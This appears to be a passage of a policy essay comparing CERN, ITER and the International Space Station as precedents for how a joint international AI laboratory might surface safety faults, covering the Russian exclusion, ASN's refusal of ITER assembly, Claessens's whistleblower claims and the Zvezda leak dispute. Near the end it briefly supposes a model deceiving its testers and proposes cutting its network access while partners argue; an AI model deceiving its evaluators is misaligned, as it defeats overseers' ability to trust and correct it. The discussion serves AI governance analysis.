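Within the experiments, the main dispute was over naming Russian institutes in papers. Papers from the large detectors list every author's institute, and some members objected to appearing alongside Russian institutes that had expressed support for the war. While the teams argued, they held back many finished papers from journals for about a year. This interfered with publication, which the convention requires, and delayed credit for the findings, but anyone could read them in preprints. In spring 2023 the teams decided to leave the names of Russian institutes out of their author lists.

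In December 2023 CERN's council, which represents its member governments, decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. These agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Russia still takes part in the fusion project ITER.

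CERN based the exclusion on researchers' employers, not their nationality. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Russians at institutes elsewhere could continue their work. Meduza (2024) noted that CERN would issue no new passes to anyone from a Russian or Belarusian institution. Many people who had been based in Geneva for years therefore had to find a new employer or lose their visas.

About 90 of them found affiliations in Europe or the United States, Physics Today reports, and a much smaller number were still looking when cooperation ended. CERN gave priority to people essential to running the accelerator or the experiments. It also helped some who had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Departing scientists stayed on author lists for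 a year, as anyone who leaves a collaboration does.

The expertise of scientists from Russian institutes was harder to replace. They had helped design, build and run ATLAS, one of the large detectors, and its remaining members had to learn what they knew and take over their tasks. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, thought the handover had worked in most cases but said there "may be exceptions where science will suffer". CERN also had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and replace equipment worth 50 million that Russia had promised for upgrades.

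CERN had more than two and a half years between the invasion and the final departures, but an AI laboratory in a similar crisis might have days. The people who built a system often know its faults best, but managers who feared theft would probably cut off their access before they could explain those faults to anyone.

The council dealt separately with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), at Dubna north of Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries and has its own agreement with CERN. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged to it. Critics consider its international status a technicality, since Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, points out that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for trying to obtain items for the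 Russian military. Hannes Jung, an emeritus physicist at the German laboratory DESY, wants the cooperation with JINR to continue.

The council's compromise allows existing work with JINR to continue, but it bars new joint projects and limits participation to scientists who were already involved. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, its guidance for the people affected, still described both the agreement and the restrictions of March 2022 as in force in 2026. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist who grew up in Dubna, worries that students who can no longer join may turn to China or put their skills to military use.

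### Who can report a concern

CERN's formal protection for whistleblowers is recent. CERN said in an older guidance page that it had no official policy, and its present policy dates from February 2025 (CERN, 2025). It has also opened a secure reporting line. According to CERN's *Whistleblowing*, people can instead go to their own managers, the head of human resources or the Internal Investigations Service. CERN requires people to report suspected misconduct, which covers fraud, harassment, abuse of authority and breaches of its rules.

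CERN's *Internal Investigations*, which describes the procedure for investigating fraud under earlier rules, says that reports can be anonymous but that the person who made one will usually hear nothing back. The investigators' findings go to the director-general, who may decide to do nothing.

Most of the people who work at CERN are not its employees. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists 12,639 users, who are visiting researchers generally paid by their home institutes, and the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff on CERN's own budget. CERN's whistleblowing rules also cover users. CERN prohibits retaliation in *Whistle-blowing* and tells "contributors" who fear it to contact human resources or use the reporting line. Its code of conduct defines contributors to include users, students, consultants and contractors.

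This protection probably does not extend beyond CERN itself. CERN can discipline a group leader who retaliates against a visitor, but it does not set the visitor's salary or decide on their next contract. If a university or ministry quietly declined to renew that contract, CERN could do little, and the visitor might lose access to the laboratory as well as the job. The Russian researchers' experience shows how much access depends on having a home institute that CERN accepts.

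Personnel who want to challenge a decision by CERN itself must use its internal procedures and then the International Labour Organization's tribunal. In *CERN's internal justice system and its reform*, slides for the CERN Staff Association, Evrard and Salomon (2025) report that four of 254 internal appeals between 2014 and 2023 succeeded, as did three of 102 complaints to the tribunal. These figures are poor evidence about whistleblowers, because the disputes were mainly about performance awards, discipline and permanent contracts, and waves of appeals in a few years raised the total. Evrard and Salomon also complain that professional lawyers defended CERN while complainants had none.

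CERN's reformed system for appeals and disciplinary cases came into force in summer 2026. A lawyer from outside CERN now chairs the panels, alongside two people from CERN, according to the CERN Staff Association's *ECHO*. The association will provide professional legal support for staff from January 2027.

These arrangements would have had little relevance to the faulty magnet connection or OPERA's loose cable, because neither was misconduct. Engineers and physicists dealt with those faults through technical meetings, outside checks and publication. Alignment failures are usually technical faults too. A joint laboratory that copied CERN's whistleblowing line but kept its results secret would lack the habits that revealed both errors.

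### Why secret work is different

An AI laboratory could not easily adopt CERN's convention. Armies and companies both want capable models, so a ban on military work would be hard to define and harder to enforce. JINR, in Dubna, already faces this difficulty. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) records the institute's declaration that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", but this has not persuaded critics such as Hryn'ova. A duty to publish would also disclose much of what makes a frontier model valuable.

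Faults at CERN are also unusually safe to disclose. Nobody else owns a Large Hadron Collider, so a description of its weak connections cannot help anyone attack a bank or a ministry. No company's share price depends on the machine. Russia, the rival in the worst dispute, was only an observer and had no vote on the council. In a joint laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose, by contrast, one of the owners' governments would stand to gain or lose from a report.

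CERN's rules would suit the institute for alignment research that De Luca-Baratta proposes, provided it studied models anyone can download. If it tested a company's newest model, the company would insist on secrecy, and researchers would again have to consider who might use their reports.

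## ITER: a national regulator over an international project

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, belongs to seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Some are openly hostile to each other, and the project, unlike CERN, has kept Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine hydrogen hot enough for its nuclei to fuse. Its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

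About 90 percent of the members' contributions to ITER arrive as components and 10 percent as money (Sirinelli, 2021). The EU covers almost half the construction cost and the other six members share the rest equally, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Each member has a domestic agency that hires companies to make its parts, and all seven share the intellectual property. This system spreads jobs and skills, but Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, wrote in *Pull together for fusion* that its drawbacks had come to outweigh its benefits.

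In-kind supply also makes it awkward to report a fault, because identifying a defective part also identifies the member that supplied it. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine sectors, five supplied by Europe and four by South Korea. An engineer who reports that a sector is the wrong shape is criticising one of these two members, and both have representatives on the council that governs the project. Some of the people who might notice such a fault are not ITER employees. The ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2022* lists 231 "project associates" separately from its 1,069 staff.

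Because the members share the designs, reporting a defect gives a rival little technical advantage. The supplier mainly risks its reputation, and every member risks a delay.

### The regulator's powers

ITER's staff, like those of most intergovernmental bodies, cannot take employment disputes to national courts, but the project must obey French nuclear safety law. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires ITER to follow the host state's rules on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, public health and the environment. The host-state regulator, France's nuclear safety authority, was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until 2025, when it became the ASNR.

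These rules were unfamiliar to many fusion scientists. Joëlle Elbez-Uzan, then ITER's head of nuclear safety, said in the ITER Organization's *The safety attitude* that no fusion project had come under nuclear safety regulation before. ITER will use large amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and its neutrons will make the surrounding materials radioactive. French law sets safety objectives and leaves the operator to propose how to meet them, so ITER has to persuade the regulator that its methods work.

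Inspectors can demand any paper or electronic document they need for an inspection, and the regulator publishes its letters to ITER online. By early 2016, inspectors had visited the site 15 times, according to the ITER Organization's *Regulator notes efforts on safety culture* (2016).

The regulator's strongest power is the hold point, a stage of construction that ITER may not begin without the regulator's consent. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) explains the most important one here. In 2013, ASN decided that ITER could not start welding the vessel's sectors together, which is hard to undo, until it had shown, among other things, that the concrete slab under the building would bear the load and that radiation levels would be safe for workers. ITER has to prove its case before it can proceed, so it can't get permission just by keeping quiet about a problem, although an incomplete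 application might still mislead the regulator.

A joint AI laboratory could accept a similar arrangement, for instance by needing a regulator's consent before training or releasing a model above a certain capability. Choosing a host would be harder. ASN criticised the handling of European and Korean sectors alike, even though France belongs to the EU, which is ITER's largest funder and a supplier of sectors. If the United States or China hosted their joint laboratory, the regulator would work for one of the two rivals, and the other would have reason to suspect its inspectors of spying. A regulator in a third country would be easier to trust but might not have enough experts. It also could not publish its letters as freely as ASN does, since they might describe how to make a widely used model misbehave.

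### Defects in the vessel

ITER asked ASN on 1 February 2021 for permission to start assembling the tokamak. Inspectors visited that July, while the request was under review. ASN's follow-up letter, *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2021), reports that parts of vessel sectors had fallen during handling at factories in South Korea in April and in Italy in May. The inspectors also followed up on the discovery that some welders' qualification certificates were false. ASN says this discovery followed an alert, but does not make clear whether it raised or received the alert.

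The inspectors asked for the forms on which ITER records changes to its design, because some of the changes affected radiation protection. ITER did not hand over all of the forms during the visit. It later sent extracts, then supplied the full set on 20 July, 18 days after the inspection. ASN called this a breach of the rules and quoted Article 14 to the director-general.

In October inspectors arrived unannounced and sampled ITER's nonconformity files, in which staff record parts that do not meet the specification. Some of the sampled files covered two of the first sectors, numbers 1 and 6, whose dimensions were wrong. A second ASN letter, *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2021), gave ITER a month to explain how this affected its plans to weld the sectors together and check the welds. The inspectors also asked why suppliers were not using the anti-counterfeiting seals that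 ITER's own specification had proposed for X-ray films of their welds.

The wrong dimensions were a separate problem from the falls. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the deformation to stresses as the metal shrank during welding. Two 440-tonne sectors have to meet along a joint more than 14 metres high, and automated welding tools can handle only small deviations from the planned shape.

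After another visit on 1 February 2022, inspectors wrote in ASN's *Contrôle des installations nucléaires de base* (2022) that the first wrong dimensions had come to light in May 2020. More than twenty months later, ITER had not approved any measures to prevent the same fault in sectors that the Korean and European agencies were still making. It had also been slow to start looking for the causes.

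The inspectors found similar delays with the fuel pipes. ITER required automatic welding but had approved a procedure for welding by hand. Staff noticed the discrepancy in July 2021 but did not open a file on it until November, while the welding continued. ASN concluded that ITER's handling of these faults showed a lack of safety culture.

ASN added in its annual report for 2021 that the nonconformities affecting the sectors' welds "had not been reported" to it. This is the clearest documentary evidence that ITER failed to pass on a known problem. The report gives no reason for the failure, and nothing in the regulator's letters suggests that anyone was trying to protect South Korea or Europe. Schedule pressure would be enough to explain the failure.

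### Why ASN refused permission

On 25 January 2022, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, told ITER in a letter that it could not begin assembly (*Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat*, 2022). The misshapen sectors were only one reason. ASN also could not be sure that the planned methods of welding the sectors and inspecting the welds would work.

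Most of the other reasons concerned radiation and weight. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than its design allowed for. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time, and it needed more cautious estimates of how much radiation would reach people working in rooms next to the nuclear buildings. It had not finished designing the shielding.

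Extra shielding would protect workers but add weight to the slab. ASN had allowed ITER to pour the concrete for this part of the slab in 2014, on condition that ITER later prove the slab could carry everything on top of it. As of 2022, ITER's calculations did not account for recent design changes or for the slab having lifted away from some of its earthquake bearings. They also left out an extreme earthquake and certain combinations of loads, such as heat together with pressure from a complete release of helium.

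Another problem, which ITER itself had reported to ASN, was that it did not know how much radioactive material from nuclear fission might escape in an accident. This might mean redesigning systems attached to the vessel, which could change the weight again.

ASN urged ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse, and recommended a thorough review of the design with help from outside the project. A month later, Perrier, who ran ITER's safety and quality department, wrote in its public newsletter that ASN had "requested some further clarifications". Perrier listed the slab, the radiation maps and the welding, but called the problems with the sectors "limited" and said that the schedule had not been affected so far. The article did not mention the recommended design review or ASN's finding about safety culture.

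This partly supports the prediction that managers admit faults more readily once outsiders know about them. ITER published an account of the problem after ASN's decision, but left out the most embarrassing parts, even though anyone could read them in ASN's letters.

### Repairs and a new schedule

ITER lowered the first completed sector into the tokamak pit in May 2022. ASN reported that ITER removed it for repair in 2023, and that work on the tokamak had stopped. By then there was a second defect, in the cooling pipes welded to the thermal shields, the panels that protect the cold magnets from heat. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* (2022) reports that some of the pipe, which is about 23 kilometres long in total, had corroded and cracked.

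To repair the sectors, technicians added metal where the edges were too low, machined them where they were too high, and checked the result with ultrasound. OneStopNDT's *X-Ray Inspections Advance Weld Verification on ITER Vacuum Vessel Sector #1* (2026) reports that they were also X-raying repaired joints early in 2026. According to the ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly* (2026), repairs to the vessel's thermal shield ended in July 2026.

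In June 2024 ITER announced a new schedule, with the first fusion experiments, using only deuterium, planned for 2035. Under the previous schedule, first plasma was due in December 2025. ITER also proposed to demonstrate the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learned in each to justify the next. ASN accepted that this suited an experiment, but warned that ITER might finish one stage and then be unable to show that the next was safe.

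ASNR's latest annual report, on 2025, is mixed. The regulator noted that repairs were continuing, that three of the nine sectors were in the pit, and that ITER planned to apply in 2026 for permission to join them. But it said ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work, needed to handle deviations better, and was not taking enough account of its many design changes. An unannounced inspection in July 2026 went somewhat better. In ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), inspectors called the work they had checked broadly satisfactory, although some files covered several faults at once and were hard for anyone not directly involved to follow.

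By the end of November 2026, seven of the tokamak's nine sectors were in the pit, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two were due in 2027.

ITER has also persuaded the regulator to change a rule. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision to exempt the vessel from pressure-equipment rules, on the grounds that magnetic forces strain it far more than its cooling water does. The vessel remains subject to nuclear safety supervision. Engineers may be tempted to hide parts that break a rule they think makes no sense, so being able to argue for a change could make them more candid.

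### Michel Claessens's account

The regulator's letters contain little about how ITER treated staff who raised problems. Most of the public claims about this come from Michel Claessens, ITER's head of communications from 2011 to 2015. In *ITER*, a report addressed to European institutions, the project's council and others, Claessens (2021) accused the organisation of silencing or dismissing employees who spoke honestly about the reactor. Claessens published the report in November 2021, after retiring, and added testimony in February and March 2022.

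Claessens had a grievance. Bigot dismissed him 23 days after becoming director-general and told him the decision had nothing to do with his competence. Claessens later worked on ITER for the European Commission, and says that ITER's managers contacted him at least three times to object to his books or his conversations with journalists.

Most of Claessens's evidence about other people comes from anonymous sources. One was a nuclear expert who, he says, lost her job days after a French news report in which she had talked frankly about safety. She found out from a monthly list of departing colleagues. In an email he quotes, a former employee said managers had dismissed three people for refusing to install untested components that could endanger maintenance workers. Two specialists in beryllium, a toxic metal that was to line the reactor, reportedly resigned because they thought managers were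 neglecting the danger to workers. One of them had drafted a presentation for senior management on the risks, but her superior disagreed with it and wanted to give the talk himself.

Claessens also describes "dozens of potentially unlawful terminations" and cites a 2018 judgment in which the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled in favor of a former head of personnel, though he does not suggest that her case was about safety. He adds that ITER staff who lose their jobs cannot claim French unemployment benefits, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

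Other documents support some of his claims better than others.

| Claessens's claim | What other documents show |
|---|---|
| Some welders had false certificates, and ASN's inspectors received documents late. | ASN recorded both in July 2021, and Claessens relied on its letter. |
| ITER could not weld the first two sectors together as planned. | ASN doubted that the planned methods would work, and ITER later repaired the sectors. |
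| ASN forbade ITER to lower the two sectors into the pit. | The letter forbade the start of assembly and advised against steps that would be hard to reverse. ITER lowered a sector four months later. |
| An accident could release radioactive iodine, because of traces of uranium in the beryllium. | ITER had told ASN it was unsure how much fission material an accident could release. ASN's letter does not mention iodine. |
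| ITER cancelled most fire protection in the nuclear buildings without telling ASN. | ASN found in February 2022 that ITER was still choosing fire protection for the fuel pipes, which does not settle the matter. |
| Managers dismissed staff for being honest about safety. | The regulator's letters do not deal with dismissals. |

The claims about the machine are therefore fairly well supported, but those about reprisals rest largely on testimony that outsiders cannot check. Either fear of reprisals or a private grudge would explain why the witnesses wanted to remain anonymous.

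The ITER Organization conceded one point, about the reactor's output. Its publicity had suggested that the plant would produce ten times the power it consumed, but the tenfold gain is measured only against the heat put into the plasma. Claessens quotes its October 2021 statement to the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* that the plant's systems together would consume more energy than the plasma produced. The organisation's response to the wider accusations has been courteous but vague. In a review of the second edition of Claessens's book on the project, it called him a "self-described whistleblower" and remarked that not everyone would agree with his conclusions, but it did not answer the allegations one by one.

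Bigot died in 2022, and his successor, Pietro Barabaschi, was blunter than the review. "We need to stop hiding problems from our stakeholders and from ourselves," he said in the ITER Organization's *New ITER Director-General* (2022), and he wanted to "get rid of whatever fear permeates reports and interactions". Barabaschi had been involved with ITER for almost thirty years and had just run the European agency that supplies five of the sectors. But he didn't mention any particular reprisal, and a new leader has some incentive to make the project's past look bad. In atw's *ITER is a First of a Kind research facility* (2022), he listed transparency with the regulator among his priorities. A year later he told the European Parliament that the project had lost trust with the French nuclear authorities, according to Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges* (2023).

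In an interview with Fahy in *When "Selling Science" misleads the public*, Claessens said that he had suffered no retaliation for his report, that ITER's present leaders had supported him, and that the period of hiding problems and dismissing honest staff was over. He had already retired when he spoke out, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a serving engineer.

A dispute over job cuts in 2026 suggests that some staff may still be afraid to speak. ITER expected an annual shortfall of about 170 million euros, a fifth of its income, because several members were likely to contribute less cash. It planned to cut 6 to 8 percent of its staff. In Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), three unions representing EU staff complained that Barabaschi had repeatedly mentioned disciplinary proceedings in a message about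 the dismissals and had told employees not to disclose the circumstances. This is the unions' account, and it concerns redundancies, not safety. But an engineer who has watched colleagues leave under those conditions may be less willing to criticise a part supplied by a member whose money the project needs.

### Who brought the faults to light

Staff were the first to find the misshapen sectors, and they measured them and opened a file in 2020. This internal report did not promptly lead to repairs, changes in the factories or a warning to ASN. Inspectors found the problem in October 2021 by reading the files, and permission to assemble the reactor depended on ITER's answers. The inspection revealed the defect only because staff had recorded it honestly.

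Claessens's report probably played no part in this, since he published it two weeks after the October inspection. Someone may have tipped off the inspectors privately, but no published document records this. Of the other reasons for the refusal, ITER had disclosed the uncertainty about fission material, and the rest came mainly from the regulator's technical review of ITER's application.

The beryllium specialists left, and ITER later decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium. ASN's reports do not link the two events. If Claessens describes the case accurately, it would fit the prediction that how an organisation treats critics is a poor guide to whether it fixes the fault.

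In 2025 ITER was more forthcoming about a suspected fraud than it had been about the sectors' defects, which inspectors found in its files in 2021. On 24 November it told the regulator that a contractor appeared to have cheated by not applying a required paint, one that is easy to decontaminate, to supports that were important for safety. Inspectors arrived nine days later. They wrote in ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025) that ITER had already suspended the work and was checking what else the contractor had made, and that the first results seemed to confirm the fraud. The fraud was probably easier to disclose than another defective sector would be, because ITER could report a contractor without accusing any of its members of supplying bad work.

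## The International Space Station: two agencies and one leak

ITER could report a cheating contractor to the French authorities without accusing any of its members. It is harder to report a safety problem on the International Space Station (ISS) without accusing a partner. A cracked wall there is part of one partner's module, and astronauts from the other partners breathe the air that leaks out through it.

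The station is a partnership between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries. Its main operators are NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* describes interdependent Russian and American segments, the latter including European and Japanese modules. Each partner keeps control over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board under a 1998 agreement. Roscosmos therefore decides how to repair a Russian module. NASA can object, but nobody has authority over both agencies the way the French regulator has authority over ITER.

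Neither agency could easily run the station alone. Docked Russian spacecraft usually provide the push that keeps it in orbit, and at least one person from each agency has to be aboard to operate it. Each agency therefore flies some of its people in the other's spacecraft. Like secondees, they still work for their own agency but depend on the other to get home. According to *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* (Howell, 2024), the partners also cannot break the station apart. This is one reason NASA and Roscosmos kept working together after Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most other space cooperation with the West.

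### Fire and collision on Mir

In the 1990s, NASA astronauts took turns living on Mir, the Russian predecessor of the ISS, and NASA relied largely on Russian mission control for information about the station. In February 1997 an oxygen-generating canister caught fire with six people aboard, including the American Jerry Linenger. In the first public accounts the fire lasted about 90 seconds, but Linenger later put it at about 14 minutes.

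That June, a cargo ship hit Mir during a docking test and punctured a module. The crew, which included NASA's Michael Foale, sealed it off and saved the station. Nobody could have hidden the collision from NASA. The length of the fire was easier to play down, and NASA could check it only because one of its astronauts had been aboard.

### The hole in the Soyuz

In August 2018 the air pressure on the ISS dropped slightly. The crew found a two-millimetre hole in a docked Russian Soyuz spacecraft and patched it with tape and sealant. According to Fortune (2018), they first suspected a micrometeorite, but Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, soon said that someone had drilled the hole. He spoke of several attempts by a "wavering hand" and would not rule out sabotage. It was unclear whether the drilling had happened on Earth or in orbit.

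The explanations had very different consequences. A micrometeorite would be bad luck, and a mistake at the factory would embarrass the Russian manufacturer. If someone had drilled the hole in orbit, everyone on board would be a suspect, including the Americans. Russian media were soon asking whether NASA astronauts had drilled it, and talk of sabotage grew when Rogozin said the hole was not a manufacturing defect.

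NASA's reply in October was so tactful that its meaning was unclear to most people. *NASA Issues Statement on Small ISS Leak Causing Problems With Russia* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that NASA took Rogozin's remark as a sign that the problem was isolated and would not affect future spacecraft. NASA added that this did not necessarily mean anyone had made the hole on purpose. A spokesperson later explained that the agency had wanted to express confidence in the Soyuz and make clear that its astronauts were not responsible. NASA had good reason not to quarrel with its supplier, because it had no other way of getting astronauts to the station at the time and the next Soyuz was due to launch a week later.

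In August 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published an unnamed official's claim that a particular NASA astronaut might have drilled the hole to go home early. NASA's head of human spaceflight publicly defended the astronaut and said the accusations were not credible.

Roscosmos does not appear to have published a cause. Rogozin said in 2019 that the agency knew what had happened but would not disclose it. Cosmonauts inspected the hole from outside on a spacewalk in December 2018, but Roscosmos kept control of the findings. Outsiders cannot examine the hole now because it was in the part of the Soyuz that the crew discards before landing and that burns up in the atmosphere.

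The crew reported and patched the leak at once because everyone aboard needed the air. After that, only the question of blame remained, and Roscosmos no longer had a shared danger as a reason to be open.

### Cracks in the transfer tunnel

The leak in Zvezda, a Russian module launched in July 2000, has lasted much longer. It is in the PrK, a short tunnel that connects Zvezda to a port where Progress cargo ships dock. Roscosmos first reported the leak in September 2019.

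The cracks are hard to find. NASA told CNN that they were invisible to the naked eye and that brackets and pipes blocked diagnostic tools. *Cosmonauts seal air leak in Russian module of the International Space Station*, about repairs in March 2021, reports that one crack was 22 millimetres long and about a tenth of a millimetre wide, slightly wider than a human hair. Cosmonauts planned to drill holes to stop two cracks from spreading and then apply sealant. Roscosmos and NASA issued separate statements on the same day, and NASA's dealt mainly with one of the cracks. Both agencies had repeatedly said that the crew was in no danger.

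Smithsonian Magazine's *A Leak on the International Space Station Is Growing* reports that the leak sped up in early February 2024. Joel Montalbano, who managed the station for NASA, said it was not affecting crew safety at that point. The leak peaked in April 2024, according to a NASA inspector general's report cited in *After Years of Air Leaks* (Rabie, 2026).

| Date | Air lost per day |
|---|---|
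| Before February 2024 | About 1 pound (0.45 kg) |
| February 2024 | Just over 2 pounds |
| April 2024 | 3.7 pounds, the peak |
| November 2024 | 2 to 2.5 pounds above the station's normal losses |
| June 2026 | 2 pounds, up from 1 |

The station can easily replace this much air, but the metal is a more serious worry. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks objects in space, told Billings that a small crack could suddenly become catastrophically bigger (*Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, 2026). He thought this unlikely, but it could lead to the loss of the station and its crew.

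NASA's station managers raised the leak's risk rating to their highest level after meeting with Russian counterparts in May and June 2024.

### The disagreement becomes public

A joint commission of American and Russian advisers reviews the station's safety, separately from the routine meetings between the two agencies' managers. Its American members belong to NASA's ISS Advisory Committee. Tom Stafford, who commanded the American half of the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission and knew the Russians well, chaired the committee for many years. After he died in 2024, Bob Cabana took over. Cabana had commanded the first ISS assembly mission, with the cosmonaut Sergei Krikalev in his crew. The two sides therefore had the kind of long acquaintance that RAND credits with helping American and Soviet specialists share nuclear locks.

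The commission met in Moscow on 17 and 18 September 2024, in person for the first time since the pandemic, but the two sides still did not agree about the leak. Cabana described the result at a public session on 13 November. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* gives his account in detail.

Roscosmos thought the most probable cause was high-cycle fatigue, meaning that slight vibrations, repeated a great many times, had eventually cracked the metal. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure and mechanical stress, stress left in the metal from manufacturing, the metal's own properties, and the environment it had been exposed to.

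They also disagreed about how the tunnel might fail. Roscosmos did not consider a breakup realistic. NASA worried about the tunnel's structure and thought it could fail catastrophically. According to Cabana, the Russians believed it was safe to continue but could not prove it "to our satisfaction", and the Americans believed it was unsafe but could not prove that to the Russians.

This left it unclear which agency had to prove what. Neither agency has to persuade the other before continuing operations on the ISS. At ITER, the project has to prove that a step is safe, because the regulator can refuse permission until it does.

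The commission recommended that experts from universities or industry determine the cause. "This is an engineering problem," Cabana said, adding that good engineers should be able to agree on it. NASA had already started to assemble a team, but Roscosmos had not. At the commission's next meeting, the agencies reported that they were carrying out the recommendation, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission*. But CNN's account suggests that each side was to supply its own experts, who might therefore be independent of the two space agencies but not of the two countries.

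The commission could tell both agencies what their engineers disagreed about. NASA's inspector general, an internal auditor, could examine only NASA but published the results. The September 2024 report made the peak leak rate and the new risk rating public. It also found that the agencies had agreed they might have to close the tunnel permanently if the leak became "untenable", but had never agreed on what that meant.

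According to the report, the station could still function after closing it, but would lose a port for cargo ships and need more propellant to hold its orbit and orientation. An agreed limit would have committed Roscosmos to giving up part of its module once the leak reached a certain rate. This may be why the limit was hard to settle, although the inspector general may simply have reviewed the matter before the agencies had finished discussing it.

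American law also brought the disagreement into the open, though slowly. It requires advisory committees like Cabana's to publish minutes of their meetings. But the November meeting was the committee's first in public since March 2020, and SpacePolicyOnline found no minutes of earlier meetings on the committee's website. NASA supplied the 2020 minutes on request and promised the November minutes soon. Outsiders had little chance to follow what the advisers thought of the leak during the years when it was getting worse.

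### Precautions without an agreed cause

The two agencies took steps to protect the crew before they had an explanation for the leak. They kept the tunnel sealed except when cosmonauts needed to unload a cargo ship. Whenever the tunnel was open, the crew closed the hatch between the Russian and American segments and stayed on their respective sides.

"It's not a comfortable thing," the NASA astronaut Mike Barratt said after returning in October 2024, but he called it the best agreement the experts on both sides could reach. He also described relations with the cosmonauts as open. Nothing in the record of the leak suggests that the crews themselves quarrelled about it, though an astronaut might be expected to describe relations that way at an official press briefing.

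In an emergency in the Russian segment, an American who had arrived on a Soyuz might be unable to get back to it. As a further precaution, NASA independently fitted foam seats over the cargo area of Crew Dragon, SpaceX's American spacecraft, so that one more person could ride home in it.

Roscosmos and NASA could both accept the hatch rule without agreeing on whether the tunnel might burst. A joint AI laboratory could adopt a similar rule for disputed alignment failures. If Chinese researchers thought that a model was deceiving its testers and American researchers didn't, the laboratory could cut the model's access to outside networks while they argued. The rule would work better if the partners agreed on it before anyone had a particular model to defend.

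### Good news that did not last

Repairs in 2025 seemed to have worked. In June, NASA postponed a private mission to the station while it and Roscosmos studied an unfamiliar pressure reading in the repaired segment (Axiom Space, 2025). The reading could have meant that the cosmonauts had finally sealed the leak. A month later, NASA confirmed that the leaks had stabilised.

A Russian official was less optimistic at a press conference before the next American crew launched that summer. He said specialists had believed they had sealed the last crack, but longer observation showed the station was still losing air. Behind the Black's *Russians* quotes the remarks from TASS. Roscosmos had good reason to call its own module fixed, so it deserves credit for the admission.

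In March 2026 Montalbano, by then a more senior NASA official, told a committee of the House of Representatives that there were no more leaks. He may have been right at the time, since cosmonauts had kept looking for cracks and sealing them. But Aviation Week's *Space Ops* quotes Richard Williams, a member of NASA's independent safety panel, saying that the cause of the cracks "remains elusive". The leading theories were fatigue, which Roscosmos favoured, and cracking to which the metal's environment had contributed, which was closer to part of NASA's explanation.

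A month after Montalbano's testimony, Cabana gave a more cautious report. The two sides had made progress in understanding the cause but still disagreed about how serious the leaks were and what they might lead to. They had agreed on a list of further tests and on keeping the hatch rule.

On 1 May, cosmonauts unloading a Progress ship noticed the pressure falling slowly again, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Might Be Ready to Give Up on Its Leaky ISS Module*.

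### 5 June 2026

In the first week of June, Roscosmos found that the leak had increased to two pounds a day and identified new places where air might be escaping. It planned a bigger repair for Friday, 5 June, in which cosmonauts would cut a bracket inside the tunnel to get a better look at one of the suspected leaks.

Russian officials told NASA about the plan beforehand, and NASA disagreed with it. Gizmodo describes the bracket as load-bearing and the tool as a saw. NASA said the method could have increased the risk to the surrounding structure. But under the partners' agreement, the tunnel was Russia's to repair.

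NASA still had control over its own crew. At 9:03 that morning, Eastern Time, its mission control told five of the seven people on board to shelter in the Crew Dragon. They were three Americans, a French astronaut and Andrey Fedyaev, a cosmonaut who had flown up with them. The other two, cosmonauts Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergei Mikaev, stayed in the station to do the work, with their Soyuz docked at the other end as a way out.

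NASA's spokesperson announced the order 13 minutes later. About two hours after that, she said Roscosmos had paused the repair to take more measurements, and the crew went back to work. NASA said it "strongly supported" the pause.

Gizmodo, citing Ars Technica, reports that the order to shelter prompted Roscosmos to back down. This is plausible, because pressing on would have meant cutting the bracket in full public view while five people waited in an escape craft. But neither agency has confirmed it, and Billings raises the possibility that the order arose from a misunderstanding between the two control centres, in which case Roscosmos may not have been about to start cutting.

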